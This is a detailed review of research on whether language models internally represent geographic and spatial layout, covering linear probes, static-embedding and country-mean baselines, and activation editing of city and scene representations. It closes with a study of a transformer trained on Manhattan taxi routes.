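|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 (countries) |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 (states) |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 (boroughs) |

The probe's world map has recognisable continents. The probe's accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so the network seems to compute the location in the earlier layers. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, only raised R² from 0.911 to 0.926. Accuracy also changed little whether the prompt asked for the place's latitude and longitude or contained only its name, so Llama-2 apparently produces this information whenever it processes a place name.

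The New York score is much lower. Gurnee and Tegmark expected this because many entries are obscure schools, churches and housing projects. It is still well above Llama-2-7B's 0.219, so larger models may know individual cities in more detail.

Part of the world result comes from the place names. About a quarter of them included a state or province, and Gurnee and Tegmark rearranged these so that it no longer came last, for example changing "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County". But the hidden state for "County" also reflects the words before it, so the probe can still use "Iowa's".

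Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, repeated the world experiment with many models of different sizes. Even tiny models produced a rough map, and R² rose steadily with size. Larger models have longer hidden states, which give a probe more weights. To check whether this explained the improvement, Godey and colleagues lengthened the hidden states by repeating them, and the scores got slightly worse.

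They also compared the errors with 3.5 million samples of the text used to train Pythia, one of the model families. The probes were more accurate for places in countries named more often in that text, though the correlation was mild. The number of people living in a place made no difference. The map's accuracy thus seems to depend on how much people write about a country. Errors shrank on every continent as the models grew, but the relative differences between countries increased.

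### A map made of country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out the main difficulty, which is that a probe could produce a decent world map even if the model represented only which country each place is in. Suppose a hidden state contains one number that is 1 for places in France and 0 for all others, another that does the same for Germany, and so on. A probe could give the French number a weight of 46 for latitude and 2 for longitude, and the German number weights of 51 and 10. It would put Paris, Lyon and Marseille on the same spot in the middle of France, but the world map would still look decent because the probe would have learned where the countries are from its own training data.

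To test this, they trained the probe without any places from one country, used it to predict the locations of that country's places, and repeated this for every country. They measured the proximity error, which for Berlin is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Berlin than Berlin's own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the average error rose from 0.071 in the ordinary test to 0.164 when the country was left out of training. The probe usually put a held-out country in the right direction from the middle of its training data, but at the wrong distance.

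If the hidden states contained only separate country labels, the probe would have had no weight for the missing country and should have done no better than chance. Gurnee and Tegmark call the result weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into latitudes and longitudes. They acknowledge that it doesn't rule out labels for groups that cross borders. If the hidden states encode "Spanish-speaking" or "Balkan", a probe can roughly place Bolivia from what it has learned about Peru and Paraguay. Country labels can't help with New York's boroughs, and the result for held-out boroughs was 0.433, close to chance.

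They also state that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. They tested this separately by altering individual neurons.

### Marcus's objection

The psychologist Gary Marcus accepted the results but rejected the conclusion that they amount to a model of the world. His main argument is that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". The positions of cities correlate with what people write about them, as Louwerse and Zwaan showed in 2009 with maps made from newspaper text, and Marcus doubted that language models recovered geography any better than such older methods. He also noted that the published map puts dozens of American cities in the Atlantic.

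The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, proposed picking a city that the probe puts in the ocean and asking the model how far that city is from one that the probe places correctly. If the answer doesn't reflect the wrong position, the model isn't using the map. Davis expected the test to show that the model wasn't using it.

The cities that appear in the Atlantic are weaker evidence than they seem, because the probe may be what places them there. Cambridge in England lies at 52.2° north and 0.1° east, and Cambridge in Massachusetts at 42.4° north and 71.1° west. If a hidden state leaves open which one the name means, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is about halfway between them, at 47.3° north and 35.5° west. That point is in the middle of the Atlantic, but the probe can predict it without the model representing a city there. The penalty on large weights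 also pulls predictions towards the middle of the map.

One can check Marcus's claim that older methods do as well by training the same probe on static embeddings. Davis's question of whether the model uses the location information is harder, and a probe can't answer it.

### The same probe on static embeddings

In the October 2026 version of his paper, Barenholtz repeated the original experiment with static word embeddings, using the same places, training and test split, and score. GloVe reached an R² of 0.50, Word2Vec 0.56 and fastText 0.59, while the three Llama-2 models had scored between 0.88 and 0.91. Fixed word associations therefore explain much of the result, but clearly not all of it.

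With one list per word, Paris in France and Paris in Texas share a list, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate list for each Wikipedia article. These lists are still static, but each belongs to an identified place. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 test places that have such a list. "Order within countries" is the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average from both.

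| Source of the numbers | R², latitude / longitude | Order within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 |
| fastText, average of the name's words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, identified place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 |
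| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 |

The lists for identified places match Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on R². This comparison favours the static lists in one respect, because the language models have to work out which place a name refers to. Wikipedia2Vec also learned from Wikipedia, the source of the dataset. Barenholtz presents the lists as proof that fixed associations can produce most of the probe's success, not as a fair competitor to the language models.

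Pythia's median error is about half that of the static lists, although their R² is the same. Its errors must therefore be less even, with many small ones and some very large ones, which R² weights heavily. Half of Llama-2's predictions are within 758 kilometres of the right place, less than the distance from Paris to Berlin, while the median error for the static lists is 2,448 kilometres, about the distance from Paris to Moscow. This difference in median error is the best reply to Marcus's doubt that language models improve on older methods.

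The improvement also comes from processing in the network's layers. Before the first layer, Llama-2's embeddings predict a place's location about as well as GloVe's, and averaging them over all tokens in the name gives scores of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude.

### Which words carry the location

Barenholtz examined which ordinary words have embeddings similar to those of place names in the east, west, north or south. Names of places further east have embeddings closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". Names of places further west are closer to the names of American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue", and names of southern places are closer to "dengue" and "madagascar". A place name's similarity to just one of these words can correlate at up to 0.45 with the place's latitude or longitude, even though the word doesn't give the place's location.

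Country names also contribute to the signal, but they account for only part of it. When Barenholtz removed the directions in GloVe that country names span, R² for latitude dropped by 0.095 from 0.47. Removing the directions spanned by random words of similar frequency lowered it by 0.032.

The theory by Karkada and colleagues, which assumes that places appear together in text more often the closer they are, helps explain why such a map is coarse. They show that embeddings encode position as a set of waves. For things arranged in a circle, like the months, and with co-occurrence that fades exponentially with distance, the strength of wave number n approaches

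aₙ = √( 2σ ÷ (1 + σ²π²n²) )

where σ describes how slowly the co-occurrence fades. The first wave goes around the circle once and separates one half of the year from the other. The second goes around twice and gives more detail. With σ = 1, the strengths of the first three are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The waves that give broad position are therefore the strongest, and the finer ones are more likely to disappear in noise. If places behave similarly, word statistics should easily separate Europe from South America but hardly separate Lyon from Marseille.

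### How much is only knowing the country?

Barenholtz also calculated the score of a predictor that uses only a place's true country, assigning each place the average position of the training places in that country. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than that of any Llama-2 model. It scores this well because the dataset covers the whole world and most of the variation in position is between countries. A model with perfect country labels and no map would therefore beat Llama-2-70B's R² of 0.911.

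The order of places within countries is a better test, and every method does poorly on it. On the slightly larger set of 6,690 test places, Llama-2-7B's correlation is 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Pythia reaches 0.20 for latitude and 0.12 for longitude, while GloVe's correlations are close to zero (0.06 and 0.05). When Barenholtz removed the within-country detail from Llama-2's predictions by replacing each one with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

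Another experiment by Barenholtz suggests that the hidden states contain more detail than these correlations show. He removed everything in them that the country label can predict, which roughly means subtracting each country's average hidden state. The probe's R² fell to 0.01 or less, as expected if nearly all of it came from country membership. But a new probe trained on what was left ordered places within countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 for Llama-2. The ordinary probe's weights presumably serve mostly to separate countries, since that reduces its total error the most, and so capture the smaller differences within countries less well.

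Barenholtz also removed what GloVe could predict beyond the country, and the correlations dropped to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing an equal amount at random left them at 0.54 and 0.52. GloVe's associations therefore explain some of the order within countries, but most of it remains.

This result is the strongest sign in these experiments of something more than country labels and simple word statistics, but it isn't clear evidence of a map. Large countries such as the United States probably influence the correlation strongly because their places are far apart, and state or province labels would produce much of the same order. Names like "Iowa's Dallas County" supply such a label directly. GloVe's results also understate what associations can do, since the lists for identified places did much better in the earlier comparison.

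### Leaving out whole continents

Holding out a country leaves its neighbours in the training data. Barenholtz held out a whole continent at a time. The table shows the median errors in degrees, alongside those from an ordinary random split.

| Held out | Llama-2-7B, latitude | Llama-2-7B, longitude | GloVe, latitude | GloVe, longitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.5 | 16.9 | 24.7 | 32.9 |
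| Americas | 26.6 | 152.5 | 19.1 | 141.9 |
| Asia | 6.5 | 70.3 | 12.0 | 76.9 |
| Europe | 34.4 | 23.6 | 37.8 | 38.7 |
| Oceania | 54.4 | 147.8 | 61.2 | 168.2 |
| Random places | 3 | 8 | 12 | 34 |

Every language model and every static embedding failed this test. Their overall R² was negative, including on the lists for identified places, so always guessing the average position would have been more accurate. For Europe, Llama-2 was off by 34 degrees of latitude, about the difference between Paris and Dakar.

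The latitude errors are evidence against a map in the hidden states. The longitude errors are weaker evidence, because a linear probe would also fail on a model with a perfect internal globe. A place on a globe can be described by its position along three axes through the centre of the Earth. On the equator, one of these coordinates is the cosine of the longitude, which falls from 1 at 0° to −1 at 180° east. A probe trained only on the eastern half of the world learns that longitude rises as this coordinate falls. A place at 80° west has the same cosine as one at 80° east, so the probe places it about 160 degrees too far east. Llama-2's error of 152.5 degrees for the Americas is similar, although a model without any map could also produce it.

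*Geo-Spatial Concept Probing*, the study of British electoral wards, avoids this problem by probing for relations instead of coordinates. Radouane and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of questions such as whether one ward is north of another, then tested them on a separate region further north. "North of" means the same thing in both regions, so the probe doesn't have to extrapolate to unfamiliar coordinates. The probes worked well in the new region for most of the small models, but not for the Mistral family. Yet most of these models often contradicted themselves in their answers to the questions. A probe can evidently find a relation in the hidden states that the model doesn't reliably use in its answers.

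In their experiment with descriptions of Los Angeles and London, Chu and colleagues also probed the layers of their fine-tuned models and found patterns that fit a spatial organisation. But their prompts contain the location, as coordinates or in an encoded form, so a probe that finds it may only be recovering the input. Giving the model only a place's name and probing for its location is a stricter test.

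### A globe as well as a flat map

Davis pointed out that Gurnee and Tegmark's probe treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, as if Fiji and Samoa, on either side of the 180° meridian, were at opposite ends of the world. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacob_drori (2024) tested whether a globe fits as well by training a linear probe on the same places to predict their three-dimensional coordinates from the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The average error, measured in a straight line through the Earth, was 535 miles (about 860 km).

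That figure makes the result look better than it is, because jacob_drori first left out the roughly 7,000 of 40,000 places for which the model had named the wrong country. The result also doesn't show that the model uses a globe. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, and a probe can find both a globe and a flat map in them. Information about each place's country would be enough for either, since a probe can learn three coordinates per country as easily as two.

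*Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) went further in separating the two shapes, using the night sky. The study ran the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects through seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. The prompts were phrases such as "the closest constellation to X is" and never mentioned coordinates. The study reduced the hidden states to the eight directions in which they vary most, then trained a probe on all the objects except one and tested it on that one. In six of the seven models, the best R² was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the median error was between 12 and 21 degrees, or roughly one to two widths of a fist held at arm's length.

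Two neighbouring stars can be far apart on a flat chart of the sky if the chart's edge falls between them, but they are close on a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich measured how much each coordinate of the sphere and of the flat chart contributed to the distances between hidden states. The chart's longitude, which jumps at the edge, contributed nothing, so the stars lie on something like a sphere, at least in those eight directions.

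This is better evidence for a shape than decoding alone, but text association could still be the source. A probe tested on Betelgeuse has still been trained on the constellation Orion and the nearby stars Rigel and Bellatrix. Berdnikov and Liokumovich themselves ask how far Karkada and colleagues' theory could explain their result, and a static baseline on the same objects would help answer that. The signal in the eight directions also almost vanished when the prompts were about other topics, such as a star's age or its discoverer. Llama-2's map of the Earth, by contrast, hardly depended on whether the prompt asked about location.

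The models can also locate objects in the sky much more accurately than the probe suggests. When allowed to reason before answering, several gave the coordinates of about 70% of the objects to within one degree. A sphere with errors of 12 degrees or more can't produce answers that precise, so the models probably recalled memorized coordinates. This supports Davis's suspicion that a decodable map may have little to do with the answers. But the probe may have missed finer information outside the eight directions.

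### How to run a sound probe test

Barenholtz recommends comparing every probe with static embeddings on the same items and then asking whether the language model's advantage is only a finer sorting into groups. Together with the other experiments, this suggests the following procedure for a test of geography:

1. **Prepare the data.** Use names without a state or country in them, and choose the layer and the penalty λ without looking at the test places. Shuffle the coordinates once and train the probe again, to check that it fails when there is nothing to learn.
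2. **Run a static baseline.** Train the same probe on static embeddings, using lists for identified places where they exist. Report the median error in kilometres as well as R², since Pythia and the static lists had the same R² but very different median errors.
3. **Run a country-mean baseline.** Give every place the average position of its country's training places. If the model's R² is lower than this baseline's, country labels alone could explain its score. For a test within one country, use the averages of states or provinces.
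4. **Hold out regions.** Leave out whole countries first and then larger areas. Train the probe on globe coordinates as well as on latitude and longitude, so that the edge of the map doesn't cause failures. Run the static baseline on the same held-out regions, because neighbouring countries share vocabulary too.
5. **Measure the order within countries.** Remove the country averages from the hidden states before training a new probe, then repeat with the averages of states or provinces. A model with only labels should lose all order at the level of its finest labels, while a model with a layout should still put Lille north of Paris and Paris north of Lyon.
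6. **Include places where words and position disagree.** The Falkland Islands share much of their vocabulary with Britain but lie off the coast of Argentina, and French Guiana has French institutions but borders Brazil. If the hidden states mostly reflect word associations, the probe should pull these places towards Europe. If they reflect position, their hidden states should resemble those of their South American neighbours in the directions that the probe reads.

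## Editing internal states to see whether the model uses them

A probe can find a location in a hidden state even if no later layer uses that location to answer a question about distance.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024) point out in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* that if every prompt produces its own hidden state, anything that can be worked out from the prompt can also be worked out from that state. A probe's score then shows only how easy it is to work out the information from the state. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention.

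### Pushing, removing and swapping

A push moves the hidden state *h* along a direction *d*, for example the one from which a probe reads latitude:

h′ = h + αd

Here *α* sets how far the state moves. A removal deletes whatever the state contains along *d*:

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

where *μ* is the average hidden state and *d* has length 1. If *d* is the latitude direction, every place ends up with the same average latitude and keeps everything else. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses edits of both kinds to study how models represent the language they are writing in.

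Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (4, 3), the average state is (0, 0), and *d* is (0.6, 0.8). The state's value along *d* is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. Pushing the state along *d* with α = 2 gives (5.2, 4.6), whose value along *d* is 6.8. Removing the state's component along *d* gives (1.12, −0.84), whose value along *d* is 0.

Activation patching replaces part of a model's hidden state on one prompt with the corresponding part from another prompt. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "Paris is in the continent of". The experimenter runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo and copies part of Tokyo's hidden state into the Paris prompt. If the model now answers "Asia", that part encodes the city's continent. If the same swap also makes the model answer "Japanese" when asked what people in Paris speak, that part encodes more than the continent.

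Any large disturbance can change a model's output, so an experimenter also needs to push the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction for comparison. The three kinds of edit can give different results. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) found that, for yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, removing a direction disrupted the model's internal comparison of paired prompts, but pushing along the same direction had no detectable effect on its answers. Swapping in a whole hidden state did change them. A push that leaves the answers unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the information.

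The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) examines sums with months, weekdays and clock times. Edits to the representation of the input had larger effects in early layers, and edits to the representation of the answer did in later ones. An edit near the end of the network may simply insert a new answer.

### Moving cities towards their true coordinates

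Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, ran the first direct test on geography, using two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained a probe to predict a city's location from the hidden state of its name, then used the probe's gradient to find the change to the hidden state that reduces the probe's error fastest. Many small steps in that direction move the state until the probe outputs the city's true coordinates, and steps in the opposite direction move the output away from them.

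One experiment used a separate classifier, trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. The classifier's accuracy rose as edits to an earlier layer moved cities towards their true coordinates and fell as edits moved them away, while random noise made no difference. When Tokyo was moved towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer. The edits evidently affected the last layer, but the classifier isn't part of the language model, so this doesn't show that the model itself uses the location.

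The other experiment tested GPT-Neo's own next-word predictions. The prompt gave a city and its district and ended with "is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues edited the layer 12 hidden state at the end of the city's name, taking 80 steps in either direction. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Measure | Towards the true coordinates | Away from them |
|---|---|---|
| Right country is the likeliest next word | +0.18 | −49.6 |
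| Right country is among the five likeliest | +0.35 | −69.8 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses its spatial representation. They suspect the gain was so small because GPT-Neo was already close to its best. But the drop of 49.6 points took its accuracy to nearly zero, so accuracy must have started at about 50%. Half the answers were wrong, and better coordinates corrected only about two in every thousand.

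The large drop is also hard to interpret, because the edits away from the truth were probably much bigger than the edits towards it. With a linear probe and squared errors, each step changes the error by a fixed proportion. If that proportion is 5%, 80 steps towards the truth shrink the error to 0.95⁸⁰, or 1.7% of its original size, while 80 steps away multiply it by 1.05⁸⁰, or about 50. A city the probe had placed 10 degrees off would end up 500 degrees off, outside the range of real coordinates. Chen and colleagues report no random edit of the same size for the next-word test, so GPT-Neo may have failed just because its hidden state was badly distorted.

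Using a country's name as the outcome has a further problem. As Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out, a location probe may only be adding up country labels. Pushing Tokyo south and west along such a probe's directions would strengthen the labels for South American countries and weaken those for East Asian ones, which is what happened. The edit may have changed only which country the city seemed to belong to. A question about distance could have helped, because moving Marseille to Lille's location leaves it in France but should reduce its distance to London from about 1,000 kilometres to about 240.

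### Changing a stated latitude or longitude

Heinzerling and Inui tested whether editing a model's hidden states changes the numbers it gives. For six properties, including latitude, longitude and birth year, they looked for the directions in Llama-2-13B's hidden states that best predict the model's own answers. They then shifted the states of 100 other people or places along these directions in 80 steps. For the philosopher Karl Popper, shifting along one direction changed the birth year the model gave from 1902 to as late as 2012.

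The size of the edit correlated less strongly with the stated value for longitude (0.55) than for birth years (0.84). This experiment is probably the closest anyone has come to changing a real place's location inside a language model, but Heinzerling and Inui asked the model only for the coordinate, not for distances to other places.

The pushes also had large side effects. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the targeted property and 0.53 for the others. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that different properties may share a direction that represents how large a number is. A push along this direction would raise a city's stated longitude without changing where the model represents the city as being, and might raise its stated population as well.

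*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) tested comparisons, such as whether Cairo's latitude is higher than Jerusalem's. In Llama-3-8B, pushing one of the two hidden states along a birth-year or death-year direction flipped answers clearly more often than pushing it in a random direction. For latitude, the gap was much smaller. But the model had answered at most 56% of the latitude comparisons correctly before any edit, so it can hardly have been using latitudes to answer them, even though it could give the latitude itself, to the nearest degree, for up to 72% of places. The experiment also counted every changed answer as a success, even if the push should have moved the answer the other way.

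Huang and colleagues tried to separate the attributes of 3,552 cities in Llama-2-7B, so that swapping part of the model's internal state would change one attribute and leave the rest alone. None of their five supervised methods could separate latitude from longitude, as one would expect if the model stores position as a single thing. However, they also couldn't separate country from language, which don't form a map. Both results could mean that the attributes depend on the same underlying fact, such as which country the city is in.

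### Switching off space neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark looked at single neurons instead. A neuron in a language model computes one number from the hidden state and adds a fixed direction, scaled by that number, back to the state. They searched for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as their location probe, and found some whose values follow the latitude or longitude of places. No one had trained these neurons to do so, and Gurnee and Tegmark consider their existence very strong evidence that the model uses spatial features.

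They also set two of these neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero, one at a time, and ran the model on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten passages where the model's prediction of the next word worsened most. For one neuron, seven of the ten involved Köppen climate codes, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna. In the worst case, the probability of the right code fell to about an eighth of its original value. For the other neuron, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten, including one that described Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

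These neurons matter for some geographical text, but they may not represent position. Several of the climate passages name the climate just before the code, so the model could have got "Aw" from the words "tropical savanna" without using the town's location. The other neuron could be a label for Europe. A list of the ten worst cases doesn't show how much the neurons matter on average, or whether switching off other neurons would have a similar effect.

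Gurnee and Tegmark also tested a neuron that tracks release dates. Fixing its value at a series of levels changed the decade in which the model placed a famous song, film and book. They report no such experiment for a space neuron. That experiment would be more informative than switching a space neuron off, because one could check whether raising its value shifts the model's estimate of a place's location in the predicted direction.

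### Replacing a stated distance with "near"

De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, studied how a model processes relations between places. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and 249 British places with more than 50,000 people. One prompt described a place as "located near the city of" and left the model to name the city. Another replaced "near" with a distance, from "five miles from" to "a thousand miles from". The researchers ran the distance prompt again with internal values copied from the "near" prompt, and measured

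effect = D(distance prompt, near prompt) − D(edited prompt, near prompt)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of next-word probabilities differ. A positive effect means that the copied values made the model's predictions more like those for "near".

Replacing the values for the end of the number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles", had the strongest effect, mainly in the first layers. Replacing those for "miles from" had a weaker effect that was spread over more layers. The effect was generally larger for longer distances, except for "a hundred miles" and "a thousand miles", possibly because people often use these phrases loosely.

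De Sabbata and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also point out that "near" is one word while each distance takes several, so the copied values replace only part of the phrase. A larger limitation for the present question is that they measure how similar the predictions are to those for "near", but not whether the predicted cities are near. A model that has learned which words tend to follow "near" could produce the same pattern without a spatial representation. One could check this by measuring how far the predicted cities lie from the starting place before and after the edit.

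### Steering objects in invented scenes

Other experiments have used scenes of objects, where a model can't answer by recalling geography. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2 3B sentences like "The cup is above the table." They found directions in the hidden states for six spatial relations, shifted the hidden states along one of them, and asked the model where the object was.

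| Direction of the push | Answers that followed it (%) |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Overall, the push worked in 74.3% of cases, and Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses this spatial representation to generate its answers. But they pushed the hidden state at the last position before the answer, so the push may have set the word "left" without changing where the model represents the object. They attribute the weaker results to "in front of" being several words, which would also be consistent with a push that acts on words. A better test would push the state for "cup" much earlier and then ask whether the table is to the right of the cup. If the push had moved the cup to the left in the model's representation, the model should answer yes.

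*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined probes, swaps and removals in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The models had to choose an answer immediately to questions about how objects lie relative to each other, which way someone faces after several turns, and where a series of moves ends. Probes partly recovered relative positions and end points from the middle layers, with R² usually between 0.2 and 0.45, but did much less well on the last layers. Swapping in a middle-layer state from a different series of moves shifted Qwen's answers towards the end point of that series, most strongly in layers 14 to 18. Swaps in the final layers had very little effect.

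An and colleagues conclude that the spatial information influences behaviour but is only "weakly integrated" into the final decision. The swaps are good evidence for the influence, but the fading in the last layers is weaker evidence for poor integration, because a model no longer needs the position once it has worked out its answer. They also found that different tasks shared only 12% to 18% of their important internal features, which is evidence against a single map for every kind of question.

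One removal result is hard to accept. Removing the most important spatial features reportedly cut accuracy on the turning task by 29%. But Qwen got only 28% of the English questions right to begin with, about what guessing among four directions would give, and the probes found practically no information about direction in its hidden states. The corresponding drop of 14.5% for series of moves is more credible, since the model had scored 62% on those.

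### Moving one city and checking all its distances

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have moved a real city's represented location in a language model and checked whether the model's distances, directions and routes all change to match. Park added the Atlantis cities through training, and chose questions whose existing answers would stay the same. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that, in a small network trained on taxi rides, changing the internal representation of the taxi's position changed its next turn to fit the new intersection in 93.0% of cases, compared with 8.0% for random edits.

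Suppose an experimenter moves Berlin four degrees due south, to the countryside near Passau in Bavaria. If the model answers from the location in Berlin's hidden state, its answers should change as follows:

| From | Distance to Berlin before (km) | After (km) | Direction of Berlin before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 356 | 798 | South | South |
| Warsaw | 517 | 679 | West | South-west |
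| Paris | 878 | 811 | North-east | East |
| Rome | 1,183 | 739 | North | North |

Routes should change too. A trip from Warsaw to Copenhagen via Berlin would grow from 873 to 1,477 kilometres, so the model should no longer suggest Berlin as a convenient stop.

Some of the four distances in the table grew and others shrank, so the edit didn't simply make the numbers larger. Both positions are in Germany, so a change of country can't explain the shifts either. The edit might still have labelled Berlin as Bavarian, which the experimenter can test by moving Berlin in half-degree steps. If the model uses Berlin's position, the distance to Rome should shrink by about 55 kilometres with each step, whereas a label would probably make it jump. If the model uses stored distances, the answers should hardly change.

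Moving Berlin to an unremarkable spot in the countryside is a better test than moving it to Warsaw's exact position, where the model might treat Berlin as Warsaw and recall published distances from Warsaw.

An experimenter can avoid several of the earlier problems by editing the state at the name "Berlin" in the early or middle layers and comparing the result with that of random edits of the same size. Heinzerling and Inui edited five neighbouring layers at once, because later layers can partly undo a change. The edit should not change the model's answers about the distance from Paris to Rome or about unrelated facts such as Berlin's population. Before the edit, the model also has to answer ordinary distance questions well, unlike Llama-3-8B, which did not do well on latitude comparisons.

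Moving a hidden state a long way needs more care than moving it a short way. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares ways of moving a hidden state from one weekday to another. Straight pushes produced unnatural behaviour, while pushes along the curve the weekdays lie on produced an orderly sequence. If cities lie on something like a globe inside the model, a straight push from Tokyo to Buenos Aires would pass close to the globe's centre, where the model has never had to represent a city. A four-degree move is short enough for this to matter little.

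If the answers about Berlin didn't change, the model might still have a map, because the edit could have missed a second copy of the location elsewhere in the network. If they all changed as in the table, and the model could not write out its working, its distances would depend on an internal location that it uses across questions. This would show that the model uses a spatial representation, but not how it calculates distances from it. The later layers might use something like the haversine formula.

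## A model trained on Manhattan taxi routes

The closest parallel to the Berlin experiment comes from a simpler kind of network, trained only on lists of turns through Manhattan. Researchers can check every answer it gives against the actual street plan, and they have examined both its routes and its hidden states. Two groups have reached conclusions about it that seem to contradict each other.

### Learning a city from lists of turns

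In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues used records of New York taxi rides from early 2014. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them, and labelled each street with one of eight compass directions. They turned each ride into a text that names the start and the destination, lists the directions of travel ("N", "NW", "E") and finishes with an end marker. The text contains no street names, coordinates or distances. They trained transformers on these texts to predict the next item.

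The training data has three sets of rides. The first has 2.9 million rides that follow the shortest path between a real pickup and drop-off point. The second has 31 million rides and adds random traffic delays, so the best route varies. The third has 91 million simulated rides of up to 100 random moves and doesn't use the taxi records.

On trips the models had not seen, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest paths gave the shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly every turn was legal, meaning that a street led that way. A linear probe on the last layer identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

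### Testing whether two routes lead to the same place

Legal turns can be weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

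The researchers therefore designed two stricter tests. The compression test uses two different routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, such as going round a block one way or the other. The same continuations are legal after both routes. The model continues the first route 30 times, and the pair passes only if the model also gives every turn in those continuations a probability above 1% after the second route.

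The distinction test uses two situations where some continuations are legal in one but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes. A perfect model scores 1 on every measure.

| Training rides | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
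| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished different places almost perfectly, but it treated two routes to the same place as equivalent only half the time. These scores depend on the 1% threshold. At a threshold of one in a million, the model's compression rises to 0.99, but its recall falls to 0.11, because a model that accepts nearly everything can't tell places apart.

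### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes imply. They asked the model for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and gave the routes to a program that had the real locations of the intersections. For valid routes, the program drew the real streets. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, it added a false street up to half a mile long in that direction, choosing the one that made the most later turns possible. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others.

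About 20% of the model's routes in this test were invalid. To check whether isolated errors could explain the strange map, the researchers mislabelled a random turn in 20% of a set of correct routes. The map from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so they concluded that isolated errors alone did not explain the model's map.

In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one and let the model continue. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid at each detour rate. In the last column, each detour was the legal turn that the model considered least likely.

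| Training rides | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% | 75%, least likely turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 | 51 |

The drop from 99% to 69% implies that nearly every ride with a detour failed. The shortest-path rides average about 38 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 68% of rides have no detour. The model could follow the best route but apparently couldn't recover after a detour.

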